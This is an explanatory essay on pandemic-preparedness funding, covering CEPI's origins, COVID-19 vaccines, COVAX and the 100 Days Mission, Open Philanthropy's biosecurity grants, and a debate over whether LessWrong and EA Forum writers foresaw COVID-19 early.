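Jeremy Farrar, a physician, then ran Wellcome, a London foundation that finances medical research. In July 2015 he and two vaccine scientists proposed a $2 billion global fund to develop the vaccines that companies would not. Some of CEPI's future partners worked out the idea at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2016, according to the forum's *CEPI Initiative Aims to Prepare Vaccines to Speed Up Global Response* (2017). Norway's prime minister, Erna Solberg, gave the reason: "The international response was too late."

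CEPI launched at Davos on 18 January 2017 with an initial $460 million from the governments of Germany, Japan and Norway and from the two foundations (CEPI, 2017). The World Economic Forum put total pledges at $700 million. CEPI's *Our Investors* also lists India as a founder, although it was not among the first funders. Gates repeated his warning about epidemics at the launch (Fortune, 2017). A year later Belgium, Australia and Canada had joined, and Devex put the budget at $625 million against a goal of $1 billion.

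### Paying before there is a market

A company normally pays for a vaccine's trials and recovers the money from sales. This doesn't work for a disease that appears rarely and unpredictably, because there may be no buyers for decades. The company also cannot run the final trial, which tests whether the vaccine prevents the disease, unless people are catching it. Candidate vaccines therefore tend to stall after the first promising results, as the Ebola vaccine did.

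CEPI pays developers to get past that point. Its grants cover laboratory work, early trials in people and a stock of experimental doses that doctors can test as soon as an outbreak starts. In return, developers accept conditions meant to keep the vaccine affordable and available where the outbreak is. John-Arne Røttingen, CEPI's interim chief executive, called the coalition "a global insurance policy". CEPI has trouble raising money because, as with insurance, donors pay every year for something they hope never to use.

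CEPI's first targets were Lassa fever, Nipah and MERS, according to CIDRAP News' *New $460 million effort takes aim at MERS, Lassa, Nipah*. MERS, a severe respiratory disease first identified in Saudi Arabia in 2012, is caused by a coronavirus. CEPI also financed vaccine platforms, which are designs that a developer can adapt to a new virus by changing only the genetic sequence or protein they carry. Both choices proved useful sooner than expected, when COVID-19 emerged.

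### January 2020 and COVAX

WHO learned of the outbreak in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. According to its later strategy (CEPI 2021), CEPI had announced three vaccine projects by 23 January, eight days before Inglesby called for funding for every serious candidate. Its partners were the American companies Moderna and Inovio, and the University of Queensland in Australia. Moderna, working with the US National Institutes of Health, produced one of the most effective vaccines of the pandemic. Queensland abandoned its candidate in December 2020 because it caused false positives on HIV tests, and Inovio's never reached general use.

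One success in three is a good rate for vaccine research. CEPI could act quickly because it had already funded several of these teams to work on MERS or on vaccine platforms. By its own count, it was the first funder of nine developers, and its portfolio came to include the AstraZeneca and Novavax vaccines. It later claimed a key role in cutting vaccine development from years to between 12 and 18 months. That claim deserves some skepticism because it comes from a fundraising document. The American government spent far more on Moderna's vaccine than CEPI did, and Pfizer and BioNTech developed theirs without CEPI. CEPI mainly helped by funding developers early, when a small grant could save weeks.

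CEPI's second task, sharing COVID-19 vaccines around the world, was new to it. It set up a scheme called COVAX with WHO and Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries. Richer members were to buy doses through a common pool, while donors paid for doses for 92 poorer countries. CEPI managed the research side and helped to finance factories. COVAX planned to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered less than half of that, because rich countries had bought up early supplies directly from manufacturers and India stopped exporting vaccines during its own epidemic that spring. CEPI now says that COVAX delivered nearly two billion doses in total and that they averted millions of deaths.

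COVAX is therefore mixed evidence of CEPI's standing. Governments trusted the three-year-old organisation to help lead the largest vaccine-sharing effort yet attempted, but had too little confidence in the scheme, or in one another, to wait their turn for doses.

### The 100 Days Mission

CEPI's most successful proposal came out of the same experience. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December 2020, 326 days after the genome of the new virus became public on 11 January. In its plan for 2022 onwards, CEPI proposed cutting that interval to 100 days.

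The British government took up the idea when it held the presidency of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. It proposed the 100 Days Mission to the other members in June 2021, and the leaders of the G7 and the larger G20 backed it, according to a joint statement with drug companies (CEPI (2022)). Britain's version also covered tests and treatments. That September, the United States set its own goal of a vaccine within 100 days.

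CEPI plans to do most of the work on a vaccine before an outbreak, because nobody can design, test and manufacture a new one from scratch in 100 days. Viruses belong to a limited number of families whose members resemble one another, so researchers can build and test a vaccine against one member and adapt it when a related virus appears. Regulators would already know the vaccine platform and its safety record. Trial sites would be ready, and CEPI wants access to regional factories that could make one to two billion doses. It cites modelling in which a COVID-19 vaccine available after 100 days would have saved more than eight million lives.

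The mission is the clearest case so far of governments adopting what an early warner asked for, and the pandemic plainly caused it. Before 2020 a 100-day target would have sounded absurd, and few heads of government would have spent time on it. But endorsing a target is easy. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which tracks progress for the G7 and G20, concluded in its fifth report that 100 days was still out of reach in many areas, that investment was falling and that the work relied heavily on a few funders (*Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow*).

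### What the donors gave

CEPI put the cost of its 2022 to 2026 plan at $3.5 billion. To raise the money, it held a summit in London with the British government on 7 and 8 March 2022. By then, hundreds of millions of people had received a vaccine that CEPI had helped to finance, and the Omicron wave had barely passed. But the timing was unlucky because Russia had invaded Ukraine less than two weeks earlier.

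The summit ended with pledges of $1.535 billion, or 44% of the target, according to CEPI's *Global community comes together in support of 100 Days Mission* (2022). Even that total owed little to the summit itself. Ravelo (2022), in *CEPI hopeful despite underwhelming replenishment*, listed more than $1 billion that was in place before it began:

- $300 million from the two foundations, half from each, as Wellcome had announced in January
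- $300 million from Japan
- £160 million, then worth $211 million, from Britain
- $236 million left over from CEPI's work on COVID-19

The summit therefore added a little under $500 million. The United States promised $150 million over three years, Norway $111 million and Germany $87 million. Canada, which had given about $89 million in the past, and Saudi Arabia, which had given about $150 million, pledged nothing that day.

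Richard Hatchett, CEPI's chief executive, told Ravelo that he had expected only a down payment, since some donors were not ready to announce and others had pledged for less than five years. He also thought research was harder to sell to donors than medicines, because donors who buy medicines know what they will get. Jaume Vidal of Health Action International, a campaign group, pointed to competition from other health funds and to CEPI's lack of the patient and community groups that lobby for the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Jenny Blair, an American advocate, was more optimistic. Congress had just set aside another $100 million for CEPI, and she considered the American money "a pretty big vote of confidence".

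Hatchett was right that more would come, but it came slowly. The coalition's accounts of its investors from December 2023 (CEPI (2024)) allow a comparison of its first two five-year periods, in millions of dollars:

| Source | 2017–2021 | 2022–2026, as of December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and other public donors | 1,924 | 1,512 |
| Gates Foundation | 120 | 155 |
| Wellcome | 89 | 192 |
| Other private donors | 29 | 1 |
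| **Total** | **2,161** | **1,861** |

Public donors had pledged another $139 million for the second period, bringing the period's total to $2.0 billion, or 57% of the target. The two foundations gave two thirds more than in the first period. Governments gave about a fifth less, and their outstanding pledges would make up only a third of that drop.

The table makes the governments look slightly less generous than they were, because the first column includes emergency money for COVID-19 and the second period still had three years to run. Before the pandemic, CEPI had hoped for $1 billion over five years and was struggling to get it. Compared with that, COVID-19 roughly doubled what donors would pay for preparedness in a normal period, though not to the level CEPI thought necessary. After the summit, only two years after the first lockdowns, CEPI's *The Global Pandemic Preparedness Summit*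 warned of "political determination seeping away".

### The missing effective altruists

The same accounts show that the movement's large funders had no visible part in CEPI. They cover all private donors up to December 2023. The named donors include Nestlé, the software company Avast and the Paul G. Allen Family Foundation, but not Open Philanthropy or any other funder known for its ties to effective altruism. Anonymous donors may have given the $1.5 million that came through Fidelity Charitable, which passes on its clients' gifts, and the $3.2 million from unnamed private sources. Together these sums are about 0.1% of the $4.0 billion CEPI had received. Individual members of the movement may also have given to a public COVID-19 appeal that passed on $10 million.

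CEPI's leaders came from government and public health. According to GloPID-R, a network of research funders, Hatchett had been deputy director of BARDA, the American agency that develops drugs and vaccines for emergencies. Røttingen was a Norwegian physician and public health official. Jane Halton, who chairs the board, used to run Australia's health and finance departments. None of them rose through effective altruism, and the nearest connection is that Halton was a player in Event 201, the coronavirus exercise that Open Philanthropy helped fund.

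Open Philanthropy looked for work that others neglected, so a fund backed by several governments was an unlikely choice. Open Philanthropy would also have been a minor donor. The Gates Foundation's *Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations* (2022) records a single grant of $150 million over 65 months, more than three times what Open Philanthropy gave the Johns Hopkins centre in its three main grants from 2017 to 2023.

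CEPI is a useful comparison because it had a record of warnings, a part in the vaccines that ended the emergency, the support of the G7 and no association with unusual ideas about human extinction. Governments still gave it little more than half of what it asked for, so distrust of effective altruism is not needed to explain why smaller groups with odder reputations got less than they hoped.

### Farrar's post and Gates's response team

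In December 2022 WHO named Farrar its chief scientist, and he left Wellcome to start in 2023. WHO knew him long before COVID-19, although the appointment looks like a reward for foresight because he had helped to conceive CEPI, had advised the British government during the first two years of the pandemic and had criticised it sharply in a book. Before the pandemic he had spent years treating and studying infectious diseases in Vietnam, including avian flu. He also sat on a monitoring board convened by WHO and the World Bank, which warned in September 2019 that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people.

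The pandemic probably made the post more attractive to Farrar and made him a more obvious choice, but it is hard to argue that he needed the post. As head of Wellcome he had controlled one of the world's largest budgets for medical research, and he left for a senior position in an organisation with chronic money problems. In 2025 WHO reorganised its leadership and moved him to a post overseeing health promotion and disease control. Røttingen, CEPI's first chief executive, has run Wellcome, one of CEPI's main funders, since the start of 2024. Both men belong to a small group of senior people who moved among institutions that already trusted them, much as Cameron moved between NTI and the White House.

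Gates did not need a post, and his warning brought him mixed attention. After the pandemic began, tens of millions of people watched his 2015 talk. Many took it as proof that he had planned the outbreak, and he became a favourite target of conspiracy theorists, as the organisers of Event 201 had.

His next large proposal did poorly. In his 2022 book *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, Gates asked governments to pay for a standing team of about 3,000 specialists called GERM (Global Epidemic Response and Mobilization). Under WHO's direction, the team would look for outbreaks, run exercises and help countries stop a new disease before it spread. He compared it to a full-time fire brigade and put the cost at about $1 billion a year.

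No government created the full-time force Gates had proposed. In 2023 WHO set up the Global Health Emergency Corps, which links emergency staff whom countries already employ. It was first activated in 2024 to help with mpox. Gates welcomed the corps as a step forward. It follows his idea that responders should train together and know one another before a crisis, but it lacks the full-time force and the funding he wanted. The prospects for a larger version worsened when the United States, long WHO's biggest donor, left the organisation in January 2026.

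The 100 Days Mission and GERM both came from people whom the pandemic had proved right, and both proposals reached heads of government. Countries could endorse the mission's goal and decide later what to pay, whereas GERM needed permanent paid staff from the start.

### The plan from 2027

In February 2026 CEPI announced its third strategy, which covers 2027 to 2031 and would cost $3.6 billion. That is almost the same amount as in 2022, and less after inflation. CEPI already counted $1.1 billion as secured and asked for the other $2.5 billion. According to Devex, the secured money includes some early pledges, and the rest was carried over from earlier grants by backers such as the two foundations.

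In the next large announcement, on 21 September 2026, Norway promised $106 million and Britain up to £100 million ($134 million), while Ethiopia agreed to continue its support without naming a sum (CEPI (2026)). Together these pledges cover about a tenth of the $2.5 billion. Norway's pledge is close to what it offered in 2022, but Britain's is more than a third lower than the £160 million pledged by the government that championed the 100 Days Mission (CEPI (2022)).

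CEPI was raising this money during the second-largest Ebola outbreak on record. By 13 September 2026, the outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had more than 7,200 confirmed cases and over 3,500 deaths, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026). Its cause is the Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the one that struck West Africa, and no licensed vaccine exists for it. CEPI was backing five candidates. The fifth had not yet entered human trials when CEPI added it in late August, with up to $16.5 million for the Egyptian company Minapharm (CEPI's *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials* (2026)). CEPI plausibly attributes the speed of its response to earlier spending on platforms and research networks, but twelve years after the epidemic that led to its founding, doctors again faced a large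 Ebola outbreak without a proven vaccine.

The memory of COVID-19 has not been enough to protect preparedness funding, and some advocates now think they should not ask for it from health budgets. At the World Health Summit in October 2026, health officials and drug company executives urged governments to treat preparedness as "biodefence", a core part of national security rather than an optional health expense (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic ‘Biodefence’, Industry And Health Leaders Urge*).

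## Open Philanthropy's biosecurity money before and after the pandemic

CEPI relied on governments, which after 2021 gave much less than it asked for. Open Philanthropy's funders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, were easier to persuade. They had financed pandemic work for five years before COVID-19 and could have expanded it at once. But the available figures show no clear jump in biosecurity grants in the four years after the outbreak. The big increase came in 2025 and 2026, and it had more to do with AI and larger budgets for every cause than with Open Philanthropy having been right about a pandemic.

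### A broad remit

Open Philanthropy took up biosecurity in 2015, the same year it began funding AI safety. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, said in *Stanford Social Innovation Review* that it chooses causes by considering how many individuals a problem affects and how badly, whether other philanthropists neglect it, and whether a funder could make progress. Its programme description, *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, called natural pandemics one of the biggest current risks, said engineered ones might become more dangerous, and noted that few other philanthropists worked on either.

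Open Philanthropy advertised for a recognised expert with substantial leadership experience to lead the work, in *Program Officer, Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness*. The advertisement covered outbreaks of any origin and mentioned support for any aspect of public health preparedness, so COVID-19 fell within the programme's original remit. Bostrom and Ord, by contrast, had worried mostly about engineered pathogens.

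The job went to Jaime Yassif, who joined from the Defense Department in 2016. Open Philanthropy introduced her as an adviser who had overseen Cooperative Threat Reduction, a programme that helps other countries secure or destroy dangerous weapons and materials. Like Beth Cameron, she had also worked on the Global Health Security Agenda. Open Philanthropy may have made at least one biosecurity grant before she arrived. *Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense*, an entry in the unofficial database Longterm Wiki, lists $300,000 in April 2015 for a panel of former American politicians and officials, but the entry failed the database's own source check.

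Yassif recommended and managed about $40 million in grants, according to the U.S. Congress's *Jaime M. Yassif, Ph.D* (2021), an official biography. The money started biosecurity programmes at several think tanks and helped create the Global Health Security Index. The first Johns Hopkins grant was $16 million, two fifths of the total. The biography's claim that these grants "rebuilt the field" is generous, since Johns Hopkins and others had kept the field going for years.

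In January 2019 Yassif moved to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, where she worked under Cameron. NTI announced her arrival along with a new grant from Open Philanthropy, its third in about two years. Andrew Snyder-Beattie joined Open Philanthropy the same year and now runs the programme. Yassif had come from government, but Snyder-Beattie had worked on extinction risk at the Future of Humanity Institute, so Open Philanthropy had someone mainly interested in the worst case before COVID-19 was known.

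### What it gave each year

Open Philanthropy often commits three years of money at once, so one large grant can distort a year's total. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours averaged 2017 to 2019 and estimated effective altruist giving to biosecurity at about $41 million a year, most of it from Open Philanthropy.

Todd's figure looks high next to the $40 million that Yassif managed in her whole time at Open Philanthropy. A large total for 2019 and research grants from outside her programme may each explain part of the gap. Open Philanthropy's *Science Supporting Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness* describes a separate science programme that has given more than $36 million in 16 grants. Counting only Yassif's grants and the $20.2 million that Johns Hopkins received in 2019 gives a lower estimate of about $60 million, or $20 million a year from 2017 to 2019.

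Open Philanthropy's public database showed $191 million for biosecurity by 17 February 2024, according to a reader's comment on the 2024 estimate *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy*. Subtracting what Open Philanthropy had given by the end of 2019 leaves between $68 million and $131 million for the next four years. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) has direct figures for 2024 onwards.

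| Period | Biosecurity giving per year, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| 2017–2019 | 20 to 41 |
| 2020 to February 2024 | 16 to 32 |
| 2024 | 30 |
| 2025 | 65 |
| 2026, up to September | more than 150 |

A high estimate for 2017–2019 implies a low one for the following years, so giving either rose by about 60% after the pandemic began or fell by about as much. The data are too rough to isolate 2020 and 2021, when a surge would be most likely, but they make a large, lasting surge unlikely. Even in 2024 the programme gave less than Todd's average for the years before the pandemic.

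The funder's published totals appear to leave out most of the later growth. Its website listed more than $200 million across over 120 grants in November 2025, and Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* listed more than $260 million across over 140 grants in mid-2026. But adding the yearly figures since 2024 to the earlier $191 million gives about $430 million by September 2026. Publication delays explain at least some of the difference. According to *Historical EA funding data* (2025), an analysis on the EA Forum, the public database may have been missing up to half of the funder's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks, and some grants will never appear there.

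### Respirators, ultraviolet light and sequencing

Yassif's grants mainly built up organisations that advise governments. Snyder-Beattie's plan relies more on equipment. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) lists four parts:

- protective equipment, such as elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubber masks with replaceable filters
- buildings and infrastructure that resist the spread of disease
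- detection systems that can pick up any pathogen, including an unknown one
- rapid development of drugs and vaccines

Far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that seems to do little harm to people, can protect a building by killing germs in the air. For detection, Open Philanthropy supports metagenomic sequencing, in which a laboratory reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage, instead of testing for one known germ. Respirators and far-UVC lamps also work without anyone knowing what the germ is, so these tools are useful against an engineered pathogen, for which doctors might have no vaccine or test.

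COVID-19 taught people about airborne disease and mask shortages, which may have encouraged these ideas. But concern about engineered germs leads to the same priorities, and Snyder-Beattie already had that concern in 2017. Coefficient Giving has since focused more on engineered germs. Its current work includes preventing mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. In April 2026 it invited proposals for preventing and responding to engineered threats, warning that AI could make novel biological weapons easier for bad actors to develop.

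The grants have changed less than the plan. Open Philanthropy's list of two dozen biosecurity grants from roughly 2023 to 2025 adds up to $32 million. Half of that went to three policy organisations:

| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank | $6.5 million |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank | $5.1 million |
| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, successor to the Blue Ribbon panel | $4.6 million |

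About $13 million more went to technical work. The largest share, $8 million, went to SecureBio, a nonprofit that develops technologies and policy proposals against catastrophic pandemics and runs a sequencing programme. The rest paid for a far-UVC study at the University of Pretoria, research on antiviral drugs, and Blueprint Biosecurity, which promotes new protective technologies. These grants were all much smaller than the sums Johns Hopkins had received. So policy work remained the largest item, although the money had moved to smaller and mostly newer groups. The unpublished grants may not follow this pattern.

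Open Philanthropy also paid people to enter the field, possibly because it had too few people for its funding. By Todd's figures for 2019, biosecurity received 10% of the movement's money but employed only 4% of its most engaged members. Open Philanthropy gave about $2.1 million to people early in their careers for work or study on the worst biological risks, and at least two later rounds added about $1 million. The shortage persisted into 2025, when *Open Philanthropy's Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness*, a recruitment post, described the area as severely short of talent. The post told readers that most of the roles did not require a background in biology, whereas in 2015 the funder had advertised for a recognised expert.

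Open Philanthropy says another $1.4 million went to projects that estimate how likely biological threats are, especially by using the historical record. Such research could test the guesses behind the programme, including those in Snyder-Beattie's own 2017 models.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has also invested in companies. It put $4.9 million over two years into Good Forever, which was to pass the money on to promising biosecurity projects as grants or investments. Under a new policy disclosed in October 2026, Coefficient Giving will donate any equity it receives from investments in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that supplies mosquito nets, according to the charity's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). By default, neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures, the foundation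 of Moskovitz and Tuna, will keep a financial interest in the companies. The charity expects no cash from the donated equity for some time.

Coefficient Giving wants to keep its AI policy work credibly independent. Biosecurity raises the same concern, because a funder that supports stricter rules for screening DNA orders would look self-interested if it owned shares in a company that sells such screening.

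### Other donors in the movement

Effective altruists outside Open Philanthropy talked about pandemics far more than they funded work on them. By December 2020, the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations to improve humanity's long-run prospects, had made five pandemic grants totaling $114,000 and had given about nineteen times as much to AI.

The donations that members report to Giving What We Can show a similar pattern. Only two of the top 100 recipients are devoted to biosecurity, even with donations after 2020 included. The Johns Hopkins centre ranked 58th with $257,000 from 17 donors, and a biotechnology company received $250,000 from one donor. Together they received less than half a percent of the top 100's total.

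Most of these donors probably left biosecurity to Open Philanthropy because they thought AI mattered more. Open Philanthropy's much greater wealth explains less, since it was also the main funder of AI safety and they still gave to AI safety. One pair of donors and their staff therefore deserve almost all the credit the movement can claim for funding biosecurity before the pandemic.

Effective altruists came to rate biosecurity more highly. The EA Survey, run by the research group Rethink Priorities, asks them how much priority each cause should get. In *EA Survey 2019*, biosecurity had the fifth-highest average rating, behind global poverty, research on how to choose causes, AI and climate change. *EA Survey 2020* found that 6% of respondents considered it the top cause, up from 4% in each of the previous two years.

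In the 2022 *EA Survey*, biosecurity ranked third, close behind global poverty and AI, and half of respondents thought it should be a near-top priority. Elsey and Moss, who analysed the results, suggested COVID-19 as a possible reason for the rise. They could not be sure, because ratings of AI and several other causes also rose, and the mix of respondents may have changed. Biosecurity still ranked third in 2024, but its rating fell while those of AI and animal welfare continued to rise, which looks like a mild case of the panic and neglect that these people had resolved to avoid.

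### Philanthropists outside the movement

Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises entrepreneurs on giving, examined whether COVID-19 had brought in wealthy donors with no connection to effective altruism. *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (2023), its guide, describes a field that had lost money since the pandemic. It says many traditional foundations were as tired of the subject as politicians were. The collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's companies had cost the field millions of dollars, and other funders had also withdrawn. The guide also estimates that less than 2% of government spending on health security was relevant to preventing the most extreme events.

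Inglesby, by then back at Johns Hopkins, told Founders Pledge that officials had "COVID fatigue" and even less appetite for anything bigger. Jason Matheny, a former White House official, was then running the RAND Corporation, a research institute that Open Philanthropy also supported. He said policymakers were sick of hearing about the pandemic and paying for it. If they were right, the pandemic made it harder to interest powerful people in the risk of a worse one.

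Founders Pledge responded by recommending SecureBio and IBBIS to its members and raising money for its own catastrophic-risk fund. IBBIS is a new body that grew out of NTI's biosecurity programme and works on DNA screening. Some new donors therefore did arrive, but they came through the effective altruist movement and supported groups close to Open Philanthropy.

*How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy* tried to measure Open Philanthropy's dominance. It put all philanthropic spending on biosecurity, broadly defined, at about $1 billion a year. Wellcome and the Gates Foundation provided about $700 million of that, and effective altruist donors about 4%. The author thought that effective altruist donors provided over 80% of philanthropic money for work aimed specifically at global catastrophic biological risks. Nearly every other organisation it found in this area, including NTI and the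 Johns Hopkins centre, also received money from Open Philanthropy.

That percentage depends partly on how work on catastrophic risks is defined. A vaccine platform that Wellcome pays for might save more lives in an engineered pandemic than a study of extinction risk, but it counts as work on catastrophic risks only if somebody labels it that way. The author acknowledged this problem, and said that the whole estimate took less than 40 hours and could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

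Neither account of neglect is fully independent of Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the estimate. Snyder-Beattie gave feedback to the estimate's author and also reviewed the Founders Pledge guide. The guide's author, Christian Ruhl, joined Snyder-Beattie's team in June 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *Christian Ruhl*. All of them had reason to stress how little others were doing. Still, a large rival funder would be hard to hide, and no one commenting on the estimate named one.

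### Why the budget grew after 2024

Biosecurity giving more than doubled from 2024 to 2025 and had more than doubled again by September 2026. Some of this growth reflects a larger overall budget. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, up more than 50% from 2024. If biosecurity funding had grown at that rate, it would have been roughly $45 million in 2025 instead of $65 million.

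The larger budget came from Good Ventures and other donors. Berger reported in March 2026 that Good Ventures was eager to give faster, and that money from other donors had more than doubled to over $200 million. He also expected the AI boom to create a wave of new philanthropists. The funder planned to give much more in 2026 to global health and farm animal welfare as well. COVID-19 had not vindicated anyone's work on farm animals, so vindication by the pandemic can't explain all of the planned increases.

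The remaining $20 million in 2025 suggests that biosecurity had become a higher priority. Open Philanthropy wrote that the pandemic had "strengthened our resolve", but a stronger resolve would be expected to show in the budget before the fifth year. When Coefficient Giving explained its expansion in September 2026, it did not mention COVID-19. It wrote that AI might soon transform the world and that it expected new money to reach the fields it supports. It also argued that people who had expected powerful AI to arrive soon were "looking increasingly correct". The vindication of these AI forecasters therefore helped to raise the budget, and biosecurity benefited because AI might help people to make weapons.

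Biosecurity funding has fallen relative to AI funding. Todd estimated that biosecurity received $41 million in 2019 and AI $40 million. In 2024 and 2025, Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants came to less than a fifth of its AI spending, which it expected to exceed $1 billion in 2026.

In his article on lessons from a decade of giving, Berger used biosecurity to illustrate the limits of building up a field early. He wrote that Open Philanthropy's grants before the pandemic had led to some meaningful accomplishments, but that the world's response to COVID-19 was "deeply suboptimal" and that governments had still not made most of the reforms the pandemic showed were necessary.

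## Forum writers and challenge-trial campaigners in 2020

In early 2020, two groups of people in and around effective altruism, without Open Philanthropy's money to spend, tried to help with the pandemic from outside government. One wrote about the virus on LessWrong and the EA Forum and later gained a reputation for having seen the pandemic coming. The other, 1Day Sooner, asked governments to let volunteers be infected on purpose so that researchers could test vaccines faster.

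Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, founded the discussion site LessWrong in 2009 for people who want to reason more accurately. Its regulars call themselves rationalists, and many are also effective altruists. Most regulars had no training in epidemiology, so an early and correct prediction about COVID-19 would have been impressive.

### What the forums published, and when

The clearest early alarm came on 26 January, when Matthew Barnett wrote on the EA Forum that the outbreak had a better than 2% chance of killing more than 50 million people within a year. He fitted an exponential curve to the Chinese case counts and noted that the virus seemed to spread before symptoms appeared, that it had no known treatment and that people had little immunity to it. He also thought effective altruists were unlikely to be in any special position to stop it. One reader offered to bet up to $100 at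 even odds that confirmed deaths would stay below 10,000 in 2020. A friend accepted, and within days the reader expected to lose.

80,000 Hours followed on 3 February with a podcast episode by Wiblin and Lempel, *What we do and don’t know about the 2019-nCoV coronavirus*. They put the chance of containing the virus at about 20%.

The post that most people remember came more than three weeks later. *Seeing the Smoke* (Falkovich, 2020) appeared on the blogger Jacob Falkovich's site on 27 February and on LessWrong the next day. It argued that people were ignoring the danger because nobody around them seemed worried, like someone who stays in a room filling with smoke because the others remain seated. Falkovich offered to be the first to stand up. The preparations he described were modest. He had sold some shares, stored a month of necessities and put off booking flights.

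| Date in 2020 | LessWrong, the EA Forum and 80,000 Hours | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 20–28 January | A cautious LessWrong thread on storing supplies; Barnett's post | Masks sell out at shops in several North American cities; 37% of Americans tell pollsters they are very concerned about the virus spreading at home |
| 31 January–3 February | First 80,000 Hours episode | The United States declares a public health emergency; The New York Times reports that many leading specialists expect a pandemic |
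| 10–14 February | 80,000 Hours interviews a researcher from the Future of Humanity Institute | Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, declares a local emergency |
| 20–24 February | LessWrong posts become almost daily | American shares start to slip, then drop sharply on the 24th |
| 25–26 February | A LessWrong thread discusses when to cancel a workshop | The CDC tells Americans to prepare for severe disruption; San Francisco declares an emergency; Canada's health minister advises people to store food and medicine |
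| 27–28 February | *Seeing the Smoke* | Italy has locked down several towns |
| 29 February–3 March | Scott Alexander advises some preparation | Shoppers empty shelves in Oregon, Seattle and Ontario |

Alexander's post *Coronavirus* (2020) referred readers to Falkovich for the reasons to prepare. He rated his confidence as very weak and asked readers not to let him overrule government agencies.

### The interview with Cassidy Nelson

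The most expert of these contributions was an interview with Cassidy Nelson, a doctor at the Future of Humanity Institute. She spoke to Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours on 11 February, around the time she was meeting British officials to advise them on pandemics. Wiblin and Harris (2020) released the conversation three days later as *Cassidy Nelson on the twelve best ways to stop the next pandemic*.

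More than 99% of the 43,000 confirmed cases were still in China. Nelson thought it unlikely that the world could stop the virus as it had SARS, and expected it to either burn out or become a permanent seasonal disease. She suspected that it was already spreading unnoticed in other countries, because doctors were testing mostly people with a link to Wuhan or unexplained severe pneumonia. These judgments all held up well. She also said outright that the outbreak was not a global catastrophic biological risk.

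Her twelve proposals came from her research group at Oxford and were mostly meant for the next pandemic. They included genetic tests that can identify any pathogen, adaptable vaccine platforms, national plans that do not assume the disease will be influenza, compulsory reporting of laboratory accidents, and controls on who can order DNA. She said that nobody had ever achieved CEPI's target of a million vaccine doses within 30 weeks, and that even this was too slow.

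Nelson was less right about containment. She wondered whether isolating the sick and quarantining their contacts, which she called 19th-century public health, no longer worked. China brought its outbreak under control with such methods within weeks. She opposed most travel bans because studies suggested that stopping 90% of travel would delay an epidemic's peak by only about three weeks. But she made an exception for island nations that could close completely before the virus arrived, an exception the Johns Hopkins experts had not made that month.

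The interview shows that a specialist at an existential-risk institute was well informed in mid-February. It is weak evidence that amateurs on the forums were ahead of the experts, since Nelson told listeners to follow Imperial College London and the Johns Hopkins centre for the best information.

### The argument that the early call is a myth

Some years later, a critic on the EA Forum compared the dates and concluded that the community had been wrong to claim it was early. The critic argued that LessWrong's alarm rose at the same time as everyone else's, or on some measures a few days later. *Seeing the Smoke*, LessWrong's best-known post on the subject, congratulated rationalists on being ahead, but it appeared two days after the CDC had also told people to prepare. The New York Times had published an article on a likely pandemic more than three weeks before the post.

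A LessWrong member had already raised similar doubts in 2020, after counting only six relevant posts up to 20 February and then four or five a day after the 27th. That was about a week behind the market. At first the member thought investors had been slow too, but reconsidered in *My stumble on COVID-19* after finding a detailed timeline of confirmed cases, because share prices had fallen when the virus was confirmed to be spreading in several countries. The member also compared Falkovich's post with a month of New York Times coverage and found it roughly in step with the newspaper.

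Defenders replied that counting posts was the wrong measure, because many rationalists had prepared early and discussed the virus privately, in group houses and draft documents. One had taken the danger seriously enough to prepare but assumed that others could work it out for themselves. An emergency department worker in Australia reported that LessWrong users had predicted hospital management's behaviour two or three days ahead. Others objected to the choice of comparisons, because many reassuring articles also appeared in February and anyone can find a few early warnings in a large newspaper after the fact.

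The market is also an odd standard, because professional investors have a great deal of money riding on such judgements, and matching them would have been an achievement. At the end of January, market-watchers still expected the virus to have little effect, according to *How the stock market started to warn us* (Marquardt, 2021). Falkovich sold a tenth of his shares on 17 February, before the market fell.

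The polls weaken the defence more. If over a third of Americans were very concerned in late January, a few worried posts by rationalists in the same week are unremarkable. But telling a pollster one is concerned takes no effort, and respondents were also surprisingly worried about Ebola and Zika. Presumably few of them went on to store food or sell shares. Settling the matter would require comparing what rationalists did in February with what similarly educated people did, and nobody collected the data for that.

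The critic concludes that the community's claim to have been early lacks support, not that the community was clearly late. This is narrower than the word "myth" suggests, and it seems right for the forums as a whole. A few individuals were early, and right for good reasons, but they were not ahead of the field. Tom Inglesby published his call to prepare for a pandemic four weeks before *Seeing the Smoke*, and by then CEPI was already paying for vaccines.

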